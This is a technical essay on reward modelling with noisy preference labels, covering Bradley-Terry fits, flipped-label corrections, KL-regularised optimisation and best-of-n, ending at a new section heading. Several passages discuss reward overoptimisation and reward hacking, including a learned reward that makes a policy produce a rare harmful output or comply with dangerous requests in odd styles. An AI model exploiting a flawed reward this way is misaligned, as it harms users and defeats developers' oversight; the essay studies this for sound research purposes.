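# Whether the best learned reward function can differ from the true reward when labels are noisy

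## What the question asks, and what an optimiser does with a reward

A reward model is a function, now usually a neural network, that rates the quality of a generative model's output with a single number. The output may be an answer to a prompt, an image or a robot's movement. Developers build reward models because the qualities they care about are too expensive to check by hand every time. OpenAI gives helpfulness and factual accuracy as examples in a post on Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People can judge these qualities, but only with care, so OpenAI trains a model to predict human preferences and then optimises the predictions.

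The true reward, r*, gives each output the value the designer cares about. Nobody has r* in usable form, so developers fit a learned reward to human labels and give that to an optimiser instead. "Optimiser" here means any procedure that uses a reward to produce outputs, such as drawing several candidates and keeping the best, retraining the model, or steering it while it generates.

According to several lines of research, when human labels are noisy, some function other than the obvious target, the true reward r*, gives better results. That function might be a rescaled reward (r* times a positive constant, or plus a constant) or a reshaped one (any other change, whether or not it keeps the ranking of outputs). The answer depends largely on how the labels are wrong.

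### Labels and their errors

A score label is a rating of one output, say 4 out of 5. A comparison label records which of two outputs the annotator preferred. Most work on language models uses comparisons, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. For each prompt, one completion is labelled "chosen" and another "rejected". Training then adjusts the reward model to lower the average of log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))), which falls as the chosen completion's reward rises relative to the rejected one's.

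The recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that output a beats output b with probability

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

A reward gap of 0 between two responses gives a 50% chance that the first is preferred, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because the formula uses only the difference between the rewards, adding any function of the prompt to the reward doesn't change the fit, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*.

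Label noise is any difference between the recorded label and the one the true reward would give. In its mildest form, the annotator records the true value plus a zero-mean error, which averages out over repeated ratings. A single high score is probably due in part to luck, so one school shrinks noisy scores towards a prior value. The Bradley-Terry model also assumes errors in scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives it from an annotator who privately scores both outputs, each with some error, and picks the one with the higher score. The formula above results if the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, while a Gaussian gives an older model that goes back to Thurstone in 1927.

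These errors show how far apart two outputs are, because close pairs get mixed verdicts and distant pairs get nearly unanimous ones. But they show this only relative to the amount of noise, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) models by dividing every reward gap by a temperature T. Doubling T has the same effect as halving every gap, so a pair that the labeller got right 90% of the time now comes out right 75% of the time. A standard Bradley-Terry fit to the noisier labels returns half the reward. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not help, because they depend only on the ratio of each gap to T.

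A flipped comparison is a label that records a preference the wrong way round, and the flip rate is the probability of a flip. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, contrasts a Bradley-Terry labeller, which errs mostly on close calls, with one that reverses the correct answer in 10% or 15% of cases, whether the pair is easy or hard. The second labeller therefore produces some labels that no reward function can explain.

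Suppose three outputs have true rewards 0, 1 and 3, and we label pairs of them by the Bradley-Terry model, then flip 10% of the labels. Without the flips, the log-odds of the labels would equal the reward gaps of 1, 2 and 3. With them, the log-odds are about 0.78, 1.42 and 1.83. No reward function can match all three exactly, because its two smaller gaps must add up to the largest, and 0.78 and 1.42 add up to about 2.2. Flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones, so they change the gaps' relative sizes, whereas a higher temperature scales all the gaps equally.

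Developers have allowed for flipped labels for some time. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, replaces the training targets of 1 and 0 for each comparison with 0.95 and 0.05, a method that goes back to Christiano and colleagues. The softer targets brought only marginal gains, which may be partly because random errors leave much of the ranking intact. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested random corruption of graded labels with an 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better answer, was 0.80 with 25% of labels corrupted, 0.76 with 50% and 0.72 with 75%. It fell close to chance, at 0.53, only when every label was random.

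Errors that depend on the item can do more harm. For scores, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives each prompt and response its own probability of a wrong label. Where that probability is high, the wrong labels dominate training and the model learns them. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) treats comparisons similarly, starting with a Bradley-Terry judgement that may then be flipped, with a probability that depends on the content of the two responses and how they relate.

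Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, traces the variation to attention. In the simplest version of his model, the log-odds of a label equal the true gap times an attention factor. If the factor is the same for every pair, the fit only rescales r*. If it varies, the fit can rank an inferior output above a superior one even though the majority verdict on every pair is correct. An even split between two answers may mean they are equally good, or that one is much worse in a way annotators failed to notice. Comparison labels alone are not generally enough to tell the two cases apart.

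### Three meanings of "optimal"

The optimal learned reward may mean the function that best fits the labels, the function closest to r*, or the function whose optimisation yields the highest true reward. With unlimited clean labels and a perfect optimiser, the distinction would not matter.

With noisy labels, the reward that best fits the data stops being the closest to the true reward once a flexible model begins to reproduce the labelling errors. Closeness also depends on the behaviour used to measure it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compares a reward trained on noisy preferences with one trained on error-free preferences in a simulated feeding task. On behaviour like that in the labelled data, the noisy reward was closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.136 against 0.165. On behaviour that arises during reinforcement learning,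 it was further away, at 0.164 against 0.130. This is one task, but the reversal matters because optimising a reward moves behaviour away from the labelled data.

Yield depends on the optimiser. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on picking the correct answer out of four, then had each one choose among 16 candidate answers on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Accuracy on the first test correlated at 0.87 with performance on the second. They also used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO, a policy-gradient method that repeatedly nudges the model's probabilities towards outputs with higher reward. Accuracy predicted little about the results of this training. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good language models, while some top scorers gave no improvement because they descended from a different base model.

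*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) even reports a negative correlation between accuracy on the same benchmark and the gains from policy-gradient training. The paper recommends measuring accuracy on prompts close to the training prompts, so some of the mismatch comes from testing on prompts that are too different. The disagreement over noisy labels is mainly about yield, and most of what follows concerns that sense of "optimal".

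### The exact optimum and the price of any other reward

To speak of yield one needs a yardstick. The simplest is the average true reward of the outputs. Much of the theory uses another, which subtracts a penalty for straying from the reference model, meaning the model as it was before optimisation. Write p(y) for the probability that the reference model gives output y, and q(y) for the probability under the new policy. The KL-regularised objective is

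J(q) = (average of r* under q) − β · KL(q, p)

Here KL(q, p) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over all outputs of q(y) · log(q(y)/p(y)). It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The positive number β sets how strongly divergence is penalised. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, give the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a policy that stays near the reference model largely keeps that model's abilities. The penalty also limits overoptimisation, in which the true reward falls while the learned reward keeps rising.

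The best policy has a short formula. Define

q*(y) = p(y) · exp(r*(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y) · exp(r*(y)/β) over all outputs and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r*(y) = β · log(q*(y)/p(y)) + β · log Z. Substitute this for r* in the objective, and the terms in p cancel:

J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q, q*)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is a penalty that is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the unique best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the same short proof. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that the argument only requires KL to be never negative and needs no calculus. He adds that control theory, reinforcement learning and the language-model literature arrived at the formula largely independently.

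The last equation also prices every mistake. The best attainable value is β · log Z, so any policy q falls short by

J(q*) − J(q) = β · KL(q, q*)

which *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) calls a standard fact. Suppose a developer optimises some other reward exactly. The loss is β times the divergence of the resulting policy from the policy that is optimal for r*. It is zero only if the two rewards differ by a constant for each prompt, on the outputs that the reference model can produce.

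When the error in the reward is small compared with β, the loss is roughly the variance of that error divided by 2β. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) finds a similar result for sequential decisions under strong regularisation, where the shortfall depends on the squared error on the advantage (how much better an action is than the policy's average). Under these conditions, the learned reward closest to the true reward is also nearly the best one to optimise, provided closeness is measured on the outputs the policy produces.

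On this objective, therefore, nothing can outperform an exact optimiser that uses the true reward. Anyone who argues for a different reward has to identify a cause that the theorem doesn't cover.

Uncertainty is the most common reason for the best learned reward to differ from the true reward, r*. The true reward is unknown, and many candidate functions remain plausible after training on noisy labels. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) therefore treat an output's reward as a random variable and ask which single number should represent it. More data reduces some of this uncertainty but not all of it. For example, comparison labels cannot reveal the temperature.

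*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves a limit on how much any learned reward can help in a simplified model where true rewards are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the average gain over the reference policy is at most σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2sM))), where s is the share of outputs relevant to a given prompt. The bound holds for both error-free and Bradley-Terry labels and for every way of fitting the reward. In this model, adjusting the learned reward can therefore bring a developer closer to the bound but not past it.

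Another possible cause is a limited optimiser, since real training uses a finite number of steps and real sampling a finite number of drafts. The remaining possible cause is a change in how the result is measured. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) defines both plain expected true reward and the regularised objective, and *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) warns that an algorithm with very low cumulative shortfall on the regularised objective may not be optimal on the plain one.

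### Scale, shape and ranking

If the reference model produces the three earlier outputs, with true rewards 0, 1 and 3, equally often and β = 1, the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 20.09. Dividing them by their sum gives the optimal policy's probabilities, about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. Halving the rewards to 0, 0.5 and 1.5 changes the probabilities to about 0.14, 0.23 and 0.63. Doubling β instead would have the same effect, because r and β appear in the formula only as the ratio r/β. Adding 5 to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor also appears in Z and cancels.

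Best-of-n works differently. The procedure draws n outputs from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Beirami and colleagues show that, when no two outputs tie, it produces output y with probability

F(y)^n − G(y)^n

where F(y) is the chance that a single draw is no better than y and G(y) the chance that it is strictly worse. Rewards enter only through the words "better" and "worse". *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) expresses the same idea for continuous rewards: best-of-n multiplies the reference density by n · u^(n−1), where u is the output's reward quantile, whereas the KL-regularised policy multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially in the reward itself.

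With four draws, the three outputs appear with probabilities of 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80. The table compares this with exact KL-regularised optimisation at β = 1, under four rewards that all rank the outputs correctly. "Loss" is the shortfall on J, measured with the true rewards.

| Reward given to the optimiser | KL-regularised policy | Average true reward | Loss | Best-of-4 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
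| 0, 1, 3 (true) | 0.04, 0.11, 0.84 | 2.65 | 0 | 0.01, 0.19, 0.80 |
| 0, 0.5, 1.5 (halved) | 0.14, 0.23, 0.63 | 2.12 | 0.15 | 0.01, 0.19, 0.80 |
| 0, 2, 6 (doubled) | 0.00, 0.02, 0.98 | 2.96 | 0.11 | 0.01, 0.19, 0.80 |
| 0, 1, 1.5 (reshaped) | 0.12, 0.33, 0.55 | 1.97 | 0.25 | 0.01, 0.19, 0.80 |

Optimising the doubled reward yields more true reward than optimising the true reward itself, 2.96 against 2.65, but scores worse on the regularised objective because the divergence penalty is larger. An experiment that reports only average true reward at a fixed β could therefore credit an adjusted reward with an improvement that a smaller β would have produced equally well. Comparisons between rewards mean little unless they hold the divergence equal or tune β separately for each reward.

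Tuning β can correct any uniform rescaling of the reward, including the halving that a Bradley-Terry fit produces when labellers are twice as noisy as the model assumes. It cannot correct the reshaped rewards in the last row, because the upper gap there is half the lower one instead of twice it, as in the true rewards, and no value of β changes that ratio. A single β also cannot correct noise that shrinks the rewards by different factors on different prompts, but this noise would not affect best-of-n, which compares outputs only within a prompt.

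Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to preserve the correct ranking. This is true for best-of-n, and *InfAlign* (2024) uses the same fact when it replaces each reward with its quantile among the reference model's outputs, which stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the reward. In the example, best-of-4 averages 2.59 and falls only 0.03 short of the optimum on J, using no information beyond the order of the outputs.

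The weakness of best-of-n is that it needs a very large number of draws to move far from the reference model. Its divergence from that model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly. OpenAI says its reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of around 10 nats (units of the natural logarithm) before the true objective began to fall, and estimates that best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to get there.

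Under KL-regularised optimisation, the size of reward differences matters as well as the ranking, and the effect can be large at the top of the scale. Wang and colleagues consider two responses that beat a good reference answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, a difference a human reader would hardly notice. At β = 1, the raw Bradley-Terry reward multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by about 10, while a reshaped reward that flattens out at high values multiplies them by 1.01. Best-of-n gives the same result with either reward. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably distinguish such responses. If they are right, the raw reward greatly shifts the policy because of a difference that may be mostly noise.

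## The view that the learned reward should match the true one, or at least its ranking

The simplest answer is that the learned reward should equal the true reward, r*, and that label noise is a measurement error to remove. The main support for this is the theorem that an exact KL-regularised optimiser does best with r*. On this view, a developer with noisy labels should model how the errors arise, include that model in the formula that links rewards to labels, and collect labels until the errors average out.

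On a weaker version of the view, the learned reward only has to rank outputs correctly. This is easier to achieve, but it works for fewer optimisers.

### Recovering the true reward from sparse comparisons

Sun and colleagues provide the convergence result on which this view depends. They address the problem that comparisons of language-model outputs are sparse. By contrast, one public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by Bradley-Terry scores had more than 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, so each model appeared in over 26,000 on average. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, but a reward-modelling dataset typically has only N/2, because each output appears in a single pair. The reward model therefore has to compute scores from features of the text, so that a comparison between two outputs also informs the scores of similar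 ones.

According to the main theorem, the preference probabilities predicted by a neural network fitted in this way converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons n grows. The differences between learned rewards also converge to the differences between true rewards, so in the limit the learned reward is correct up to an added constant, which is harmless.

The theorem assumes a temperature of 1, so with noisier annotators the learned reward would still be a scaled-down copy of r*. Convergence may also be slow. Ignoring logarithmic terms, the error bound shrinks as n^(−s/(s + d)), where d is the number of features and s is larger for smoother rewards and for data with fewer lopsided pairs. If s is 4 and d is 2,000, doubling the data lowers the bound by about 0.14%. Real rewards may be easier to learn because they may depend on far fewer features, but the theorem doesn't show that.

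The guarantee is also weakest for pairs in which one output is almost always preferred. A small error in the preference probability p becomes an error about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the reward gap. This factor is 4 when p = 0.5 and 101 when p = 0.99. Sun and colleagues conclude that annotators should compare outputs that are fairly close in reward.

Ordinary Bradley-Terry noise seems to average out in experiments. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on 300,000 comparisons, 33.6% of which had labels that differed from an error-free annotator's. The results still followed the square-root-logarithmic curve that their theory predicts, though the fit was slightly looser than for noiseless labels. For noisy labels, the theory predicts this curve only with more comparisons.

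### Noise that cancels during training

Another argument for leaving the reward unchanged is that some noise does little harm even if nobody removes it. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which samples outputs from the policy, multiplies the gradient of each output's log-probability by its reward, and averages the products. Suppose each recorded reward is r* plus an independent error with mean zero. The error's product with the log-probability gradient then also has mean zero, so the estimated gradient is unbiased.

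The noise still adds variance. For a policy that produces one output and stops, the extra variance is at most σ²W²/K, where σ² is the noise variance, K is the number of sampled outputs, and W² is the mean squared length of the log-probability gradient.

Timor and colleagues use this bound to ask whether a fixed budget is better spent on a few careful ratings or many careless ones. The bound is smallest when the price of a rating multiplied by its noise variance is smallest. They find that if some noise remains at any price, the cheapest ratings are best, because sampling more outputs reduces the variance more for the same money than buying more careful ratings.

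The unbiasedness result does not carry over to systematic errors. If the recorded reward is r* plus a bias that depends on the output, the expected gradient is the true gradient plus the gradient of the average bias, and more sampling does not remove the second term. A reward model trained once on noisy labels has errors of this kind, because any error the labels left in its score for an output recurs every time that output appears. The result therefore covers fresh ratings collected during training, but not a frozen reward model.

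### What flipped labels do to a Bradley-Terry fit

Flipped comparisons are the clearest case for correcting the noise model, because one can calculate both the damage and the repair. Let g be the true reward gap between outputs a and b, σ the logistic function, and e the flip rate. The record shows a as the winner if a won and the label survived, or if b won and the label flipped:

P(recorded winner is a) = (1 − e) · σ(g) + e · σ(−g) = e + (1 − 2e) · σ(g)

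When labels flip with a fixed probability e, the recorded win probability is a linear function of the true one. If a developer compared each output with a fixed opponent and used the recorded verdicts as rewards, flips would multiply the policy gradient by 1 − 2e, shrinking it without changing its direction. The distortion arises when a Bradley-Terry fit converts the recorded probabilities into log-odds and treats those as reward gaps.

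At e = 0.1, true gaps of 1 and 2 shrink to 0.78 and 1.42. A true gap of 4 gives a recorded probability of 0.886, so the uncorrected fitted gap is 2.05. Recorded agreement cannot exceed 90%, however obvious the better answer is, so no fitted gap can exceed ln 9, or about 2.20.

For three answers with true rewards of 0, 2 and 4, the gaps implied by the noisy labels are again inconsistent. The two neighbouring gaps add up to 2.83, but the outer gap is 2.05, so no set of scores fits all three pairs. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores put neighbouring answers about 1.21 apart, or 61% of the true gap. Both gaps shrink by the same factor here, so a lower β would correct for it.

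When the true rewards are unevenly spaced, the relative sizes of the gaps change too. For true rewards of 0, 6 and 7, the same procedure gives gaps of 1.90 and 0.65 instead of 6 and 1. The first gap shrinks to about a third of its size and the second to about two thirds, so no single β restores both.

Flips can even reverse the ranking when comparisons are sparse. Suppose annotators compare answer A, with a true reward of 6, only with an answer worth 0. They compare answer B, with a true reward of 5, only with an answer worth 2.5, which they also compare with the answer worth 0. An uncorrected fit puts A at 2.18 and B at 3.31, because flips shrink the one large gap more than the two moderate gaps combined. B ranks above A even though most labels on every pair are correct, and collecting more labels on the same pairs would not help.

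### Putting the flip rate into the model

The repair is to fit the formula that generated the labels. If e is known, solving the equation above gives

σ(g) = (P − e) / (1 − 2e)

where P is the recorded probability. A recorded probability of 0.886 becomes (0.886 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.982, whose log-odds are 4, the true gap. All the pairs then agree on one set of scores, and the ceiling disappears. In practice a developer doesn't invert each pair separately but maximises the likelihood of the labels under the flip formula, which leads to the same rewards given enough data.

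Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the training loss instead. They work with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model and treats β · log(q(y)/p(y)) as the reward, the same relation that links the optimal policy to r*. Let L(a, b) be the usual loss when a is the recorded winner. Their loss replaces it with

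[(1 − e) · L(a, b) − e · L(b, a)] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose a is the label before any flip. With probability 1 − e, the label is recorded correctly and the loss is the expression above. With probability e, the label is flipped, and a and b swap places in that expression. When we average the two cases by their probabilities, the L(b, a) terms cancel and the coefficient of L(a, b) is ((1 − e)² − e²)/(1 − 2e), which equals 1. The corrected loss on noisy labels therefore equals, on average, the ordinary loss on clean ones.

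Chowdhury and colleagues contrast this with conservative DPO, a popular method that adds the two terms with weights of 1 − e and e instead of subtracting one from the other. The softened targets in *B-Pref* are the same idea with e = 0.05. Softening moves the learned gaps further from those of r*, because the flips have already pulled every recorded probability towards one half and softening pulls it closer still. At e = 0.1, a true gap of 4 comes out as 1.44, compared with 2.05 without any correction. Softer targets may still help by discouraging a flexible model from memorising wrong labels.

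Chowdhury and colleagues tested versions of DPO on generating positive film reviews and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. When they flipped many labels, ordinary DPO got significantly worse, and their corrected version performed better than both ordinary and conservative DPO.

The correction requires more data. For a simple class of policies, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the shortfall in true reward grows at most in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e) times the square root of d/n, where e is the flip rate, d the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. Keeping the bound constant takes 1.6 times as many labels at a flip rate of 10% as with no flips, and 25 times as many at 40%. The bound leaves out constants, and large gaps take the most labels to measure. With 10% flips, estimating a gap of 1 to a given precision takes about 1.7 times as many labels as without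 flips, while a gap of 4 takes about nine times as many.

### When the assumed rate is wrong

Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the flip rate is known, and in practice they choose it by cross-validation. The table shows the gap that the corrected formula gives when the true rate is 10% but the developer assumes a different one.

| Assumed flip rate | True gap 1 | True gap 2 | True gap 4 |
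|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 0.78 | 1.42 | 2.05 |
| 5% | 0.87 | 1.65 | 2.56 |
| 10% (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 11% | 1.03 | 2.10 | 5.17 |
| 15% | 1.18 | 2.67 | no finite value |

Assuming too low a flip rate corrects only part of the distortion, and assuming too high a rate can be worse. With an assumed rate of 15%, recorded agreement under the formula can be at most 85%, but annotators agree on the pair with the widest reward gap 88.6% of the time, so the fit increases that gap without limit. The error is largest at the top of the scale, where a KL-regularised optimiser is most sensitive to it. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also reports simulated conditions in which assuming a positive flip rate makes methods less accurate.

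Estimating the flip rate from the labels is possible but easy to get wrong. When 80% of annotators agree on a pair, the true reward gap could be 2 with 10% of labels flipped, or 1.42 with none flipped. Only a pattern across many pairs can distinguish the two cases, such as agreement that stays below 100% even when one option is obviously better. A flexible model can also fit its reward to some of the flipped labels, which is why *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), a study of crystal generation, estimates the rate on held-out comparisons.

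Labels alone also cannot distinguish a reward r with flip rate e from the reversed reward −r with flip rate 1 − e, however many there are, because both predict exactly the same labels. The usual solution is to assume that e is below one half. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) considers several annotators, some of whom may systematically prefer the worse option. Reversing both the reward and every annotator's trustworthiness leaves the likelihood unchanged, but a policy trained on the reversed reward is optimized for the opposite goal. Recovering r* therefore always depends on some outside knowledge about the annotators, even if it is only that most of them are trustworthy.

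A single rate also cannot correct flips that are more common on some items than on others, such as those that *When Human Preferences Flip* models.

### Asking only for the right order

Given these difficulties, Sun and colleagues propose a less demanding target, which they call order consistency. A learned reward is order-consistent if, for any two outputs, it gives the higher score to the one with the higher true reward. Such a reward is a strictly increasing function of r*, but the gaps between its scores can differ from the true gaps. In the conference version of the work, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue that order consistency is enough for sampling-based optimisers and for problems where the policy makes a single choice and receives its reward.

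Annotators can also get the order wrong, and we can observe only how often a model agrees with them. Sun and colleagues assume that an annotator is never worse than chance and becomes more accurate as the gap in true reward widens. Under these assumptions, they prove that a model that agrees closely enough with the labels must also agree with the true order. But the guarantee requires nearly clean labels. In one setting of its parameters, the model has to match 99.9% of recorded labels, and annotators have to be correct about 99% of the time on all but a small share of pairs. The theorem then guarantees the correct order on at least 87% of pairs, minus that share. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, no model could meet the condition without memorising errors, so support for order consistency under heavy noise has to come from experiments.

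The proposed method labels every chosen output 1 and every rejected output 0, instead of modelling pairs. It then trains an ordinary classifier on these labels and uses the classifier's log-odds as the reward. If annotators compare each output with a random alternative, the classifier learns the output's overall chance of winning, which rises with its true reward. Uniform flips change that chance p to e + (1 − 2e)p, which leaves the order unchanged, so the method avoids the reversal of A and B above as long as the opponents are random.

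Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches across more than 12,000 training runs. They used six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without supervised fine-tuning) and two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. They also varied how they sampled responses, the number of labels (5,000 to 40,000) and the error rate (5% to 38%). The labels came from a gold reward model, which stands in for the true reward. They then used each learned reward to pick the best of 500 responses and scored that response with the gold model.

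The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong. Above that, the classifiers lost less performance as errors increased, and they also did better at every dataset size in the main comparison. This is a problem for the stronger version of the view, because it shows that the right noise model does not guarantee the best reward when the number of labels is limited. The simulated annotators followed a logistic error curve, so the Bradley-Terry model had the correct form of noise, up to scale, but the classifiers still did better without trying to recover the gaps.

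The runs also showed that much label noise comes from the choice of pairs. Two responses from one model to one prompt are often similar in quality, which makes them hard to rank. In a simplified Gaussian model, Sun and colleagues calculate that annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly at one level of variance in quality and 84.3% at ten times that variance. Comparing responses to different prompts increases the variance in quality, and it improved results in the experiments. It helped most when responses to the same prompt were close in quality, where same-prompt comparisons often produced useless reward models.

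### Optimisers that respond to shape

Best-of-500 depends only on the ranking, so the experiments by Sun and colleagues could not have detected harm from distortions of the reward that preserve the ranking. They chose it partly because training a separate language model for each of 12,000 runs would have taken too much computation. Order consistency is not, in general, enough for other optimisers, as a small example shows.

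Suppose an agent can take a safe action that always leads to an outcome worth 1, or a risky one that leads to outcomes worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. The risky action is better because it averages 1.5. If the learned reward instead assigns these outcomes 0, 1 and 1.5, their order is unchanged, but the risky action averages 0.75, so an optimiser that maximises expected learned reward picks the safe one. A correct ranking of outcomes therefore does not guarantee a correct ranking of gambles over them. Ranking outcomes correctly is enough when the policy chooses the final output directly, as in answering a single prompt, but an agent whose actions have uncertain effects also needs the sizes of the gaps between rewards.

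Under KL-regularised optimisation, the sizes of the reward gaps matter even for single answers. In the earlier example, the answers had true rewards of 0, 6 and 7, and flipping 10% of the labels reduced the gaps to 1.90 and 0.65. If the reference model gives the bad answer 98% of the time and each good one 1% of the time, and β = 1, the optimal policy under the true rewards gives the bad answer 6% of the time. Under the uncorrected rewards, which rank the answers correctly, it gives the bad answer 83% of the time, and the regularised objective, computed with the true rewards, falls from 2.77 to 0.88.

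Most of this damage comes from scale. If the developer lowers β from 1 to about 0.37 when optimising the uncorrected rewards, the loss shrinks from 1.89 to about 0.04. In this example, tuning β removes nearly as much loss as a full noise correction would, provided the developer can measure true reward well enough to tune it. The remaining loss comes from the change in the rewards' shape, and it would be larger if flips had also changed their order.

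Policy-gradient training adds a further complication, since a correct ranking with tiny gaps between outputs can make progress very slow.

### How well ordering survives flipped labels

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) examines whether a model trained on flipped labels still orders new pairs correctly. It analyses DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss respectively. All three are standard losses that don't correct for flipped labels. The analysis covers a limited number of training steps, as in real fine-tuning, and measures risk as the share of new, correctly labelled pairs that the model orders wrongly.

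Im and Li describe each prompt by the language model's internal representation of it, a vector with d components. Prompts of two types form two clusters of vectors, and the correct preference depends on the cluster. The parameter γ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated. If the clusters also point in sufficiently different directions, then with high probability the risk is at most a constant times

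exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

as long as the flip rate stays below one half by a margin that shrinks roughly as the square root of (log N)/N, where N is the number of labels. The flip rate does not appear in the bound on the risk, only in the condition. With tight clusters and enough data, a model trained on 30% flipped labels can therefore order new pairs almost as well as one trained on clean labels.

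For d = 512, the exponential is about 0.47 at γ = 1/8 and 0.00004 at γ = 1/2, so the result is strong for tight clusters and very weak for loose ones. For loose clusters, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2e)²). The bound by Chowdhury and colleagues implies the same dependence on e, although the two papers study different losses. As the flip rate approaches one half, the expected risk rises roughly linearly to one half, where the model is guessing.

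Experiments with Llama 3.1 8B followed the same pattern. Im and Li used Anthropic datasets that test whether a model endorses statements expressing a given trait, and flipped up to half of the labels. On "willingness to make acausal trades", where the two groups of statements lie far apart in the model's representation, accuracy held steady up to fairly high flip rates. On "desire to remove safety precautions", where they lie closer together, accuracy began to fall at much lower flip rates. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the groups better and tolerated more noise, while a smaller model did worse on both counts.

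These results favour the ranking version of the view, since uncorrected training recovers the order but not the gaps. But the test pairs came from the same distribution as the training pairs, and the statements fall into two clearly separated classes. Im and Li also note that the analysis covers only training on a fixed dataset, not online learning from a model's own new outputs.

### Why low error may not be enough

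Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) object in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can have a low average error on its test data and still produce a policy with high regret, which falls far short of the best achievable true reward. This can happen even when every label is correct, because optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the data.

They first prove a result in favour of the view. If the data distribution gives every possible output some probability, a low enough error guarantees low regret. Lukas Fluri, in a summary of the paper, gives a sufficient bound on this error proportional to the probability of the rarest state and action in the data, and says that it is tight up to a factor of √2. But language models can produce an enormous number of outputs, most of them with tiny probability, so no realistic test error would be low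 enough.

The converse result starts with a fixed error tolerance. If some bad policy relies on outputs whose total probability in the data is below that tolerance, a reward model can stay within the tolerance and still make the bad policy optimal. If the number of bad policies that use entirely separate outputs is at least one divided by the tolerance, no data distribution is safe. With a tolerance of 1%, a hundred such policies are enough. Fluri's example is a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests. It could comply in many unusual styles, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji, and the training data will contain hardly any examples of most of them.

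A KL penalty does not remove the problem. Suppose a harmful output has a probability of one in a million under the reference model, and the learned reward wrongly scores it 14 but correctly scores everything else 0. The average error is 0.000014. At β = 1, the optimal policy weights the output's probability by exp(14), about 1.2 million, and so produces it 55% of the time. Under best-of-500, the output has only about a 0.05% chance of appearing among the draws. Good results under best-of-n are therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to use with stronger optimisers.

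Requiring only the right ranking does not solve this problem, because this reward model would order almost every test pair correctly. Despite the objection, r* is still a valid target, since it would still give the best policy. But low test error does not establish that the learned reward is close enough to r*.

These results all concern the worst case, so they show that a harmful reward model compatible with the data exists, but not how likely training is to produce it. Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and calls the results "weak evidence" that current alignment methods are not mature enough for high-stakes use.

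Label noise makes such failures more likely, because rare outputs have few labels to average over. In a dataset of a million comparisons, a kind of output that makes up one in a million outputs appears in about two comparisons. If it is obviously bad and 10% of labels are flipped, there is a 1% chance that it is labelled the winner both times. Among a thousand such kinds of output, around ten would win both comparisons by chance. If a kind of output has won every comparison, an unregularised Bradley-Terry fit that scores each kind separately raises its score without limit, and an optimiser then shifts the policy towards it.

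## The view that noisy scores should be shrunk towards a prior

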